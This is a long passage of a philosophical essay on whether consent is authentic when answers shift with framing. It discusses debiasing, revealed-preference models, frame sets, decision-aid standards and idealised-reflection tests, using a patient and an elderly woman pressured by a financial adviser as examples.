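Chwang wants to help patients pass this test by removing the framing effect before they decide, which psychologists call debiasing. He imagines a hat that makes its wearer recognise equivalent frames and respond to them alike. In practice, he suggests that doctors explain at length that 90% survival and 10% mortality mean the same thing and that people react differently to the two phrases. Simply stating both figures, or looking for a neutral wording, has its own problems. He wants medicine to move from informed consent to informed and debiased consent.

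The evidence that debiasing works is mixed. Chwang cites one experiment in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and another in which a simple questionnaire eliminated them in medical decisions by asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that had mattered most to them. Director is extremely doubtful, and quotes the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them.

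These findings are compatible. In both of Chwang's examples, getting people to think through the options helped, and neither example depended on a lecture about framing. The long explanation he recommends therefore has less support than the questionnaire he mentions only briefly. The experiment on advance directives described earlier suggests the same, since people who had been told about the default still tended to follow it.

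If a patient keeps switching her answer even after a thorough explanation, Chwang thinks the right response depends on what consent is for. If its purpose is to secure fully rational and autonomous decisions, her consent has no moral force. If it is meant to give her a fair chance to opt out, the doctor's honest effort may be enough. But effort can't establish authenticity. If Ruth's answer still changes with the wording after an adviser has tried hard to explain framing to her, it is no better evidence of her values than it was before.

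Debiasing could also influence the answer. Chwang considers a patient who would consent under every frame if told to think like a scientist, but refuse under every frame if told to think like an insurance agent. She would pass the robustness test either way, with opposite answers. He replies that there is no evidence that this happens and that doctors could correct it with further debiasing. His reply is reasonable for a hospital with nothing to gain from a particular answer. But a firm that earns more when Ruth agrees would have an incentive to try several debiasing exercises and keep the one that led people to say yes most consistently.

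### Better in every frame

Economists have a similar problem. They usually infer people's preferences from their choices, and this inference fails when the choices vary with the frame. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes relying only on the parts of a person's behaviour that don't conflict.

Let *X* be a set of available options and *d* the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the wording, the default or the time of day. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that the person is willing to choose from *X* under *d*. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation *P*\*:

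*x P\* y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any relevant pair (*X*, *d*) in which *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

An option *x* is better than *y* for this person only if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. A patient who picks surgery over radiation in both frames ranks surgery higher. If she picks surgery in one frame and radiation in the other, neither ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept this incomplete ranking.

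They prove that a series of improvements under this relation can never lead back to where it started. They also prove that the relation never overrules choice, meaning that if a person chooses something under any of the relevant conditions, no available alternative counts as strictly better for them. Any other relation that never overrules choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

For the patient who switches, this means that neither her yes nor her no is a mistake. Hanna also thinks her choices conflict, but he concludes that her consent is irrelevant to what the surgeon may do. Bernheim and Rangel only rank options by how good they are for her, and their mathematics doesn't determine whether the surgeon may operate.

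Their conditions include more than descriptions, so in Ruth's case we could also ask whether she would have signed in the fifth minute as well as the fiftieth, or if the box on the form had already been ticked.

Adding a condition to the list can remove a ranking but never create one, so with enough strange conditions, hardly anybody would rank anything above anything else. Bernheim and Rangel recognise this problem and allow economists to leave out some choices, such as those made when people are confused or manipulated. But then the verdict on Ruth depends on who draws up the list. Her adviser's firm could help her pass by testing only two similar sentences, and a determined critic could probably find some wording that would make her fail. Excluding the talk of "falling behind" as manipulative would also require first deciding what counts as manipulation, the same difficulty that arose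 in repairing the but-for test.

### A hundred patients

Doctors rarely see the same patient decide under two frames. Asking twice doesn't fully solve this, because people may remember their first answer and the order of the questions can affect their choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much we can learn about a group when each person decides only once.

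Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would agree to an operation under frame A, and 50 of the same 100 would agree under frame B. A hospital could estimate both figures by assigning patients to the frames at random. Suppose also that everyone who would agree under B would agree under A, an assumption Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity.

The 50 who agree under B then agree under both frames. The 20 who refuse under A also refuse under both. The remaining 30 agree under A and refuse under B. That leaves 70 consistent choosers, of whom 50 agree, and 50/70 is about 71%. In general, if *a* is the share who agree under the more encouraging frame and *b* the share under the other, the share of consistent choosers who agree is

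*b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

The same arithmetic applies to the lung-cancer experiment, where 82% of people chose surgery in the survival frame and 56% in the mortality frame. If monotonicity holds, 56 of every 100 people would choose surgery in either frame, 18 would choose radiation in either frame, and 26 would choose surgery only in the survival frame. Of the 74 consistent choosers, about 76% favoured surgery.

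Monotonicity would fail if some patients distrusted cheerful statistics and agreed only when the doctor talked plainly about deaths. Suppose ten of the 100 patients are like that. Then 40 always agree, ten always refuse, and 40 agree only under A, so 80% of the 50 consistent choosers agree. With 20 such patients, the figure is 100%. In this example, 71% is the lowest possible share, and the share is exactly 71% only if there are no such patients.

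In the simple case, we can't tell from the calculation what the 30 switchers want. They might all want the operation but lose their nerve when they hear about deaths, they might all prefer to avoid it but get carried away by talk of survival, or they might have no settled preference. If every patient has a settled preference, and consistent choosers choose what they prefer, then between 50 and 80 of the 100 patients want the operation. Without the monotonicity assumption, the range widens to between 30 and 100.

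We can conclude that 71% of the switchers also want the operation only if they resemble everyone else. Goldin and Reck examined that assumption using records from a large American firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when the firm enrolled them unless they objected, 86% did. By the same calculation, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. But groups of employees with more consistent choosers also contained more people who preferred to join, which suggests that the switchers were less keen. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the switchers preferred to join. A different model, in which people stick with the default when the decision matters little to them, gave an estimate of 56%. The data can't show which model is right, so any estimate of the switchers' preferences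 depends heavily on the economist's assumptions.

The calculation also doesn't identify which patients are switchers. Of the 80 who agree under frame A, 50 would also agree under frame B and 30 would not, but all 80 give the same answer under A. With monotonicity, anyone who agrees under frame B must be consistent. A doctor who wants a yes that doesn't depend on the frame could therefore use frame B, the less encouraging one. But all 30 switchers would then refuse, and any of them who really want the operation would be false fails.

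Some of the 70 consistent patients could also be false passes. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same thing in every frame are choosing what they prefer, but they acknowledge that this fails when another bias operates in every frame. Their example is a person so impatient that they take a smaller sum now over a larger one later, whichever is the default, even though waiting would serve them better. Ruth's fear of being a burden could work in the same way. If the adviser had stirred it up enough, she might have signed whether the form described the arrangement as handling every transfer for her or as moving her money without asking her.

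## Whether any description of a choice is neutral

The robustness test compares a person's answers under equivalent frames. Critics can object that every frame influences people, so none of their answers is the one they would give if left alone. They can also object that nobody can say which frames are equivalent, so someone whose answer changes may be responding sensibly to different information.

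### Every frame at once, or a neutral one

The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp proposed that doctors disclose all the relevant frames, so that a patient hears both the survival rate and the mortality rate. Chwang doubts that this reveals what the patient really wants. A natural pessimist might become more hopeful than she would like whenever she hears the word "survival", even with the deaths mentioned beside it. Another patient might fix on whichever figure comes first, and agree to "90% survival, 10% mortality" but refuse "10% mortality, 90% survival". She would still be subject to a framing effect, because each combined statement is itself a frame.

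Chwang's patients are hypothetical. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, points to evidence against order effects of this kind. The worry about the word "survival" has more support. In an experiment reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people leaned towards surgery whether they saw survival rates alone or both rates, but were less inclined to choose it when they saw only mortality rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for a toxic but effective treatment. The survival rate may draw attention away from the mortality rate, or it may correct a misleading impression that the mortality rate gives on its own. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what people choose without any frame.

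Chwang argues that even a pie chart, which avoids the words "survival" and "mortality", isn't neutral, because someone has to choose its colours. A patient whose eye is drawn to red might agree to an operation when the survivors are shown in red and refuse when the deaths are. He also imagines two patients who refuse on hearing "10% mortality" but agree on seeing the chart. Only one of them may really want the operation, because some people identify with their fear of loss and others would rather be without it. Chwang cites research suggesting that pie charts can eliminate framing effects, but even if every patient answered consistently, that wouldn't prove their answers fit their values.

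Defaults are even harder to avoid, since something has to happen if a person does nothing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein emphasised this in *Nudge* (2008), their book about steering people's choices without restricting them. The American firm that changed its pension plan, for instance, had to either enrol the employees who never replied or leave them out. Even if it had told everyone to tick a box, it would still have needed a rule for those who didn't.

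Silence isn't consent, so by default the adviser may not touch Ruth's money until she agrees. This gives leaving the money alone a special moral status, but the default still influences people, since some who would gladly hand over their savings never get round to signing.

Director argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that a doctor who can't avoid manipulating a patient one way or the other should steer the patient towards what is good for them. He considers a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that hardly excuses him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Director answers that Jones should bump people harmlessly. This is a fair answer for a doctor who wants what the patient wants, but a firm that words its offer to increase sign-ups is more like Jones, because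 it uses unavoidable influence for its own benefit.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

"90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent: if either is true, so is the other. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that a rational listener may still respond to them differently, because the listener also learns which sentence the speaker chose, and speakers don't choose at random. Two frames are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for cases where the choice does reveal something relevant.

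Let *C* be the fact that a new treatment works better than the usual one, and let *A* and *B* be the survival frame and the mortality frame. If doctors are more likely to use *A* when *C* is true than when it is false, Bayes's theorem implies that

*P*(*C* | doctor says *A*) > *P*(*C* | doctor says *B*).

Suppose that half of new treatments are better than the usual one, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others, and the mortality rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should think it 67% likely that the treatment is better than usual, because 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. If she hears a mortality rate, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%.

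People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to roll a die, which in some cases was weighted, six times and describe the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

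Listeners can draw information from how something is described. In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full. Speakers also reveal their opinions through the descriptions they choose. Participants describing a research team to a manager were more likely to quote its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was hopeless, although its record was the same.

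Inferences that people draw from the wording of a description seem to cause at least some framing effects. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. These experts were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

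A patient who would say yes to a treatment described as "90% survive" and no to the same treatment described as "10% die" may reasonably be taking her doctor's wording as a hint each time. But the hint is useful only if the doctor's wording depends on how good the treatment is. If Ruth's adviser uses whichever wording sells best, it will describe good and bad products the same way, and she can't learn anything about the product from it. She might still infer what she would if the speaker were honest.

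Perceptive listeners may still be swayed by how a description is worded. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which hints that boys set the standard, and others read the reverse. People who were better at detecting such hints in a separate task were more likely to conclude that the group presented as the standard was naturally more skilled.

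Information leakage explains some experiments better than others. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, both programmes appear in the same frame, so it is unclear why the wording would hint at one of them. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that it does, though there are signs that it might. When Sher and McKenzie let people word each programme as they liked, 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

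### "At least" 200

The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people may read the two versions of the disease problem as describing different outcomes. If they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain option really is better in the first version. Yeo reports that 64% of the participants in one of Mandel's experiments said they had understood the numbers as minimums, and 30% as exact. When Mandel added the word "exactly" in another experiment, the framing effect disappeared.

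Yeo applies this to surgery. A patient who hears that 10 out of 100 patients die may think that at least 10 die, so the number of deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 100. If she hears that 90 survive, she may think that at least 90 do, so the number of deaths could only be from 0 to 10. In the most extreme case, she would consider every number in the range equally likely and expect 55 deaths in the mortality frame and five in the survival frame. Yeo thinks she might well give more weight to numbers near the stated one, which would make the misunderstanding smaller. But any such misunderstanding would mean that the frames hadn't given her the same information, and Hanna's argument requires them to.

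Mandel's explanation has not held up well as a complete account. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his experiment before it was published, with about two and a half times as many people, and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". They also noted that the drop in Mandel's data could have been chance. Earlier researchers had usually found that the effect vanished when they described both programmes completely, giving the numbers saved and lost. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults and found that some of the effect remained. The "at least" reading may be enough to produce a framing effect, but it isn't the only cause. Yeo's advice is still sensible, because saying "exactly 10 die" or giving both figures adds only a word or two to what a doctor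 says.

### When both answers make sense

Some people change their answer even though they know the facts are the same. Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that this can be rational. His main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and thinks they can be a reasonable response when several important values conflict.

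Agamemnon knows there is only one act, so ideally he should weigh everything about it together and reach one verdict. But if his values don't determine how to weigh a daughter against a fleet, he can't reach that verdict however carefully he thinks. Bermúdez also distinguishes such cases from the standard experiments, whose participants typically don't notice that the two options are the same.

McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about less tragic choices. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. If she buys it at $15 under one description and declines under another, neither choice goes against her values. They also question whether people want to be consistent. Kahneman wrote that people subject to framing effects wish they could avoid them, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that he and Tversky offered only anecdotes as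 evidence. In two earlier experiments by Deborah Frisch, between 31% and 53% of the people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently saw nothing wrong with doing so. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let the doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence her. Just over half thought it would be in her interest, and reading arguments for and against made no significant difference.

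A patient who changes her answer when the wording changes hasn't necessarily given defective consent. She may have taken a hint from the wording, and if the hint was accurate, her agreement may be well informed. She may have misunderstood a number, in which case she wasn't properly informed, but the doctor can correct that. Or she may have been torn from the start. In that case, saying yes was no mistake, but it is weak evidence that she values the operation more than avoiding it, and whoever chose the wording may have made the decision for her.

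A tester can rule out some of these explanations by supplying the missing information in every frame. The doctor could state how the treatment compares with the usual one, say what he recommends, and add "exactly" to the numbers. If the patient still switches, it is hard to attribute the switch to hints about the comparison or the recommendation, or to the "at least" reading. Ruth's tester could tell her what other advisers charge and that the firm chose its wording to increase sign-ups.

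### A stated set of frames

The best reply to the neutrality objection is that the robustness test doesn't need a neutral frame. The tester states a set of frames that an honest speaker might use and checks whether the person would agree under all of them. Chwang makes much the same point when he says that if a decision stays the same across frames, we don't have to defend any one of them as privileged. The result is therefore relative to the set, and consent that is robust over five frames may not be robust over fifty.

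The choice of which descriptions to test can determine the verdict, even when every description is reasonable. Suppose a patient has agreed to an operation that exactly 90 of 100 patients survive, and we know how he would answer under each new description.

| Frame added to the set | His answer | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly 90 of 100 patients survive" | Yes | Pass |
| "Exactly 10 of 100 patients die" | Yes | Pass |
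| Both figures, deaths first | Yes | Pass |
| Pie chart with the deaths in red | Yes | Pass |
| "One patient in ten dies" | No | Fail |
| "Ten funerals for every hundred operations" | No | Fail |

A tester who stopped at the pie chart would call the patient's consent robust, but one who also included "one patient in ten", which an honest surgeon might easily say, would not. Mentioning the funerals would be accurate too, but a surgeon would probably do so only to frighten him. As with Bernheim and Rangel's conditions, adding descriptions to the list can make the test harder to pass but never easier.

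A set of frames can easily be very large, since a leaflet with six facts can present them in 720 orders. Suppose that a patient has a 98% chance of saying yes under each frame, independently of the others. Her chance of saying yes under all *n* frames, and so passing the test, is 0.98^*n*, which is about 82% for ten frames, 13% for a hundred and one in two million for 720. Real answers aren't independent, since someone who has agreed under a hundred orders will probably agree under the next, so the chance would fall more slowly. A few people, like Enoch's Christian Scientist, might give the same answer however anyone put the question, but almost nobody else's consent will pass if the set includes every possible true description.

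### Who should choose the frames

Neither the firm that wants Ruth's signature nor someone determined to void it should choose the set of frames. One alternative is to ask Ruth. In a passage that McKenzie and colleagues quote, Kahneman wrote that the decision maker should consider both versions and then judge whether they differ enough to justify different choices. This respects her view of what matters, but she can only judge the frames that somebody shows her.

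Medicine has a more practical model. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, founded in 2003, sets standards for leaflets and other tools that help patients choose between treatments. According to Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, its latest update covers 11 areas, including balanced information, communicating probabilities and disclosing conflicts of interest. According to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, IPDAS recommends that designers show both positive and negative frames, compare options over the same period and with the same denominator, use words, numbers and diagrams, and put the probabilities in the context of other events. Another IPDAS criterion, quoted in *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template for people* with a genetic risk of cancer, is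 that tools show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, for example with similar fonts and order.

These recommendations give a tester a short list of frames that experts chose before anyone knew how a particular patient would answer. The advice about context also deals with some information leakage, since a patient who knows the usual survival rate has less need to guess it from the doctor's wording. But the standards are for informing patients, and they put the frames side by side. A robustness test has to present them separately, to comparable groups or to one person on different occasions, because someone who sees both rates together gives only one answer.

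Yeo's rule that doctors should treat frames as innocent until proven guilty can help keep the set up to date. Under this rule, doctors should correct a frame when there is evidence that it reliably misleads people and correcting it would be little burden. Chwang thinks doctors need to deal with only the most important framing effects, just as they need to disclose only the most important facts. A tester could therefore start with the standard formats and add a new one if research shows that it changes many people's answers and honest speakers use it. That would probably add "one patient in ten" and leave out the funerals and most of the 720 orders.

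In Ruth's case, a regulator or another body with no stake in her answer could draw up the list of frames before the adviser went on sale. The list should include the wording the adviser used and an equally accurate but less appealing version. The firm could suggest frames but not remove any.

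## Agreement on reflection and the conditional fallacy

Changing the wording of a choice can reveal that a person's answer is unstable without revealing which answer is really theirs. Many people would say that the way to find out is to think it over properly, with all the facts. The reflection test turns that advice into a standard:

*S*'s agreement to *x* is authentic if and only if *S* would agree to *x* in conditions *R*.

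Here *S* is the person, *x* is what they have agreed to, and *R* is careful, informed thought. On the evidential reading, agreement in *R* only makes authenticity more likely. On either reading, the test has no content until someone specifies what *R* involves.

### What the conditions contain

Philosophers have mostly worked on *R* to define what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes "full information" accounts, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the ways her life might go. Authentic consent need not serve a person's good, since a woman can sincerely agree to lend money to her hopeless brother, knowing what he is like. But a test of consent can use the full-information conditions without claiming that they define a person's good.

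Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks which of a person's desires would survive if they repeatedly and vividly brought all the relevant available information to mind at the right moments. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. It uses only information, so nobody may influence the result with prestige, loaded language, rewards or punishments. This rules out a voice telling Ruth that she is "falling behind."

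In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defines a rational plan for a person's whole life as roughly the one they would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after carefully considering the consequences. He imagines that this person makes no mistakes in reasoning or about what they really want, and settles on whatever best realises their more fundamental desires.

Peter Railton demands far more. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the key passage of his article *Moral Realism* (1986), in which a person A gains "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and all the facts about A's psychology, circumstances and history. The resulting person, A+, also never errs in choosing means to an end.

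Under Brandt's conditions, Ruth would repeatedly picture what her daughter actually thinks about looking after her, and her dread of being a burden might fade if her daughter doesn't mind. Under Rawls's, she would ask whether the arrangement serves her fundamental desires, and the dread might be one of them. Under Railton's, she would know everything the adviser did during the hour, so Railton's conditions already include a kind of disclosure test. Nobody can turn Ruth into Railton's A+, but she could sleep on the decision, and researchers can study what happens when people reconsider.

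### Why an imagined yes should count

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's use of an imagined agreement, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not even a weak form of contract. Enoch compares appealing to imagined consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

This is a good objection to substituting an imagined yes for a missing one. Enoch thinks that a dictatorship whose every policy fitted its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say. But Ruth did say yes, and the reflection test is about whether her actual yes fits her own commitments. That is a question of non-alienation, the value Enoch thinks imagined agreement can serve.

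Critics also argue that hypothetical consent is unnecessary. An unconscious patient who would have accepted a blood transfusion would have had reasons, such as wanting to live, and those reasons alone seem to justify treating her. Enoch answers that the doctors needn't know her reasons. She might have accepted out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and it is enough that she would have accepted. Similarly, Ruth's wish to delegate can be her own whether it comes from boredom with money or trust in experts.

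Enoch admits that this answer may not work when the conditions include being rational, because asking what someone would accept if they were rational is close to asking what there is good reason to accept. If *R* is demanding enough, the adviser's firm could prove that its funds are good and argue from this that Ruth would have agreed, without knowing anything about her.

Too much rationality can also remove the commitments the test is meant to detect. Enoch supposes that, if fully rational, the man who refuses a transfusion because he fears needles would lose his fear, and the Christian Scientist would lose her faith. Both would then accept the transfusion in *R*, so the test would give the same result for both refusals, though only hers was part of who she is. A version of *R* meant to detect authenticity therefore has to leave deep commitments in place, including ones a philosopher considers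 mistaken.

It is less clear what *R* should do about weakness of will. Another of Enoch's patients is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone, but if he were conscious, he would give in to the temptation to go on living and ask for the blood. He agrees to it if *R* only wakes him up, but refuses if *R* also strengthens his will. Enoch isn't sure what to say, and suspects that both the patient's commitment and the consent he would give if conscious matter.

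He has also questioned why anyone who defines a fact by people's reactions should want to improve those reactions first. In his analogy, which Sobel (2009) recounts in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, it makes sense to charge a watch's battery before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Sobel replies that information lets people respond to an option as it really is. Someone trying to find out which ice cream they like best would sensibly clear their palate between flavours, even though only their own liking makes a flavour their favourite.

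Enoch's challenge is less of a problem for the evidential reading. On that reading, Ruth's consent is already authentic or inauthentic before anyone tests it, just as it is already a certain time before anyone checks a clock, so better conditions may make the test more accurate. Sobel's answer helps here too, because it explains why someone who understands the arrangement is a better guide to Ruth's values than someone who doesn't.

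### How imagining the condition changes the fact

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake he found in many parts of philosophy, which he called the conditional fallacy. Suikkanen illustrates it with colour in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*. Suppose that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in good light. A shy chameleon is green when alone but blushes red whenever people look at it. It would look red if people looked, so the definition implies that it is red even while it is alone and green. The mistake is to explain an actual fact by what would happen under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the fact.

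The same thing can happen with consent.

1. A woman whose mother and aunt had breast cancer agrees to see a genetic counsellor, because she doesn't understand what a genetic test could tell her.
2. To apply the reflection test, we imagine her with full information and ask whether she would agree to the appointment.
3. Full information includes everything the counsellor could explain.
4. Her informed self therefore has no use for counselling and turns it down.
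5. The test classes her actual agreement as inauthentic.

Nobody steered this woman, and her lack of information gave her an excellent reason to agree. The test supplied that information before asking the question, which removed her reason. The case is modelled on one discussed in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson, 2003), in which a person has reason to visit a library because there is something they don't know. Robertson also discusses Sobel's example of a food that people are glad to have tasted once but never want again. An informed self who had already tasted it would decline, so the test would also condemn a newcomer's agreement to try it.

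Ruth's agreement fails the test for the same reason. A fully informed Ruth would know every fund's charges and could work out the best mix herself, so she wouldn't need an adviser, even a scrupulous one. Her agreement would fail even if she had wanted to delegate for years and nobody had pressed her. People delegate to experts because experts know more than they do. Nearly all such agreements will fail a test that assumes an omniscient client, so Ruth's result has nothing to do with what her adviser did.

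The fallacy can also let manufactured consent pass the test. Suikkanen describes the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who can't shake hands after losing without flying into a rage and hitting his opponent. A calm and rational version of him would want to shake hands, but the actual player shouldn't. Suppose a casino talks a compulsive gambler into accepting a large line of credit. A calm and informed version of the gambler would accept it, since unused credit costs him nothing and might be useful in an emergency. The gambler's manufactured consent passes the test because this calm version of him lacks the compulsion that the casino exploited.

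Reflection can distort the result even without new information. Suikkanen (2019), in *The advice models of happiness*, describes Fred Feldman's objection to the theory that people are happy if they would judge that things were going well when they compared their lives with their life-plans. A spontaneous woman may be perfectly happy without a plan. If somebody made her draw one up and measure her life against it, she would probably be dissatisfied, because she never meant to live by a plan.

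Some agreements are equally spontaneous. If a friend rings this woman on a Friday night and suggests driving to the sea, she might say yes at once because she loves doing things on impulse. After an hour's thought about petrol, sleep and chores, the trip would no longer be an impulse and she might well decline, even though her actual yes was as much her own as anything she does.

### Idealising less

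The simplest repair is to put less into *R*. Robertson finds a modest version in Bernard Williams's theory of reasons for action, on which a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from the motives they already have. As Robertson reads him, the deliberator needs only the facts relevant to this decision. The counselling patient can meet that standard. She knows that she doesn't understand genetic tests and that the counsellor could explain them, and she agrees. Ruth, likewise, can know what the adviser charges, how the firm is paid, and that she is no expert on funds.

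This is close to what people ordinarily mean by thinking something over, and it handles most agreements to take lessons or advice. But Robertson describes a case in which even modest idealising goes wrong. Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have a reason to take the pill, yet any version of her who could deliberate soundly about it would refuse.

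Robertson calls the case contrived, and Emma would hardly have the capacity to consent anyway, but there are more ordinary cases. A man who spends recklessly whenever he is upset might agree to let his wife hold his bank cards. If he always thought soundly about money, he wouldn't need the arrangement and might find it humiliating. He agreed to it because he knows he doesn't always think soundly.

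### Asking the informed self for advice

Railton leaves the informed self, A+, as knowledgeable as before but asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself. Michael Smith later described this as treating the ideal self as an adviser rather than an example. The calm squash player would himself shake hands, but as an adviser who knows the actual player's temper, he would want him to go and cool off.

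The repaired test of consent would be:

*S*'s agreement to *x* is authentic if and only if *S*+ would want *S*, as *S* actually is, to agree to *x*.

The counselling patient now passes, because her informed self knows how little she understands and wants her to see the counsellor. The gambler fails, because his informed self knows what he would do with the credit. The spontaneous woman can drive to the sea without reflecting, because her ideal self reflects for her, much as Suikkanen suggests in defending theories of happiness against Feldman. In Ruth's case, *S*+ can consider whether delegating is right for someone with Ruth's knowledge and patience.

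However, *S*+ no longer agrees to anything. In *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, Suikkanen and Southwood discuss this difficulty in theories that base morality on what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Ideal versions of us can want us to live by a certain rule, but they can't agree that we will, because only we can decide that. Similarly, only Ruth can give Ruth's consent. The repaired test therefore shows whether an imagined adviser would approve of her yes, and we need a further reason to think this adviser speaks for Ruth.

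Southwood's solution is to let the ideal selves make conditional decisions. People can decide now to take ibuprofen if they drink too much on Saturday, and can make such plans even for circumstances that will never arise. *S*+ could likewise decide to hand over the money if she ever has Ruth's abilities and circumstances. This restores a kind of agreement, although still an imagined one.

Asking what an ideal adviser would say has one advantage over imagining that the person says yes. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. His agreement depends on your asking, which you haven't done. An ideal adviser who shared his values could take account of how much being asked matters to him.

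### Errors that survive the repair

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a case in which switching to advice doesn't help. A man wants above all never to become stupider than he was, and would rather die if he did. His idealised self, A+, shares this wish but is vastly cleverer. A+ imagines being in the man's condition as a catastrophic decline, so he wants the man to die, even though the man's mind is as good as ever.

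Ruth could have a milder wish of the same kind. Suppose she has always meant to hand her finances to someone else if her mind began to fail. Compared with *S*+, Ruth's mind is very weak, so an *S*+ who made the same mistake would want her to sign immediately. The philosopher Liz Harman suggested avoiding this mistake by holding fixed what the original wish was about. Ruth's wish was about a decline from her own former abilities, and she hasn't declined.

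The conditional fallacy comes from imagining people too different from us. Southwood worries about the opposite mistake of making too many concessions to how we are, which he calls the concessional fallacy. Suppose affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, and hardly any of them do. Ideal people drawing up rules for our actual circumstances might settle for a smaller share because they know we won't give the full one. Southwood replies that they could still agree on the full share unless we would fail to give it even after agreeing to it. He also thinks this version of the problem doesn't affect an adviser who only has to want something for us.

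An adviser who only has to want something for Ruth can still endorse manufactured consent. Suppose that by the fiftieth minute the firm's software has made Ruth so anxious about her daughter that she won't sleep until she has signed. Looking at Ruth as she actually is, *S*+ might want her to sign and get some rest. The test would then favour the firm because signing relieves anxiety that the firm's own software stirred up. The repair holds the person's actual circumstances fixed, which is a mistake when the influencer created some of them.

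Defenders of approaches like Williams's argue that ideal-adviser theories risk an error closely related to the conditional fallacy, and can avoid it only by accepting the idea behind such approaches. Something like this seems right for consent. If *S*+ wants an outcome for Ruth that no amount of sound thinking could bring Ruth herself to want, the test may have identified what is best for her, but not her own judgment. On any calm morning, the reckless spender can see the point of giving up his bank cards. It is reasonable to ask that Ruth be similarly able to see the point of the advice, even if she couldn't have seen it at the end of that hour.

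### One informed self or several

In the mid-1990s Sobel, Rosati and Don Loeb each criticised full-information accounts. Sobel and Rosati both questioned whether any single person could appreciate every life open to them. Sobel's example was an Amish woman who knows nothing of other ways of living. Her experience of her life depends partly on that ignorance, so somebody who had already sampled the alternatives couldn't experience it as she does. Making the ideal self forget each life before trying the next doesn't obviously help, because that self still has to compare them at the end from some particular point of view. Rosati argued that appreciating different lives requires traits that no one can have all at once.

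The objection is less serious for consent to a single act than for a theory of the whole human good, because a patient deciding about a tooth doesn't have to compare every life she could lead. But Ruth was deciding about the rest of her life, and one attraction of delegating was that she could stop thinking about money. *S*+, who knows every price and charge, is badly placed to appreciate the peace of not having to know them.

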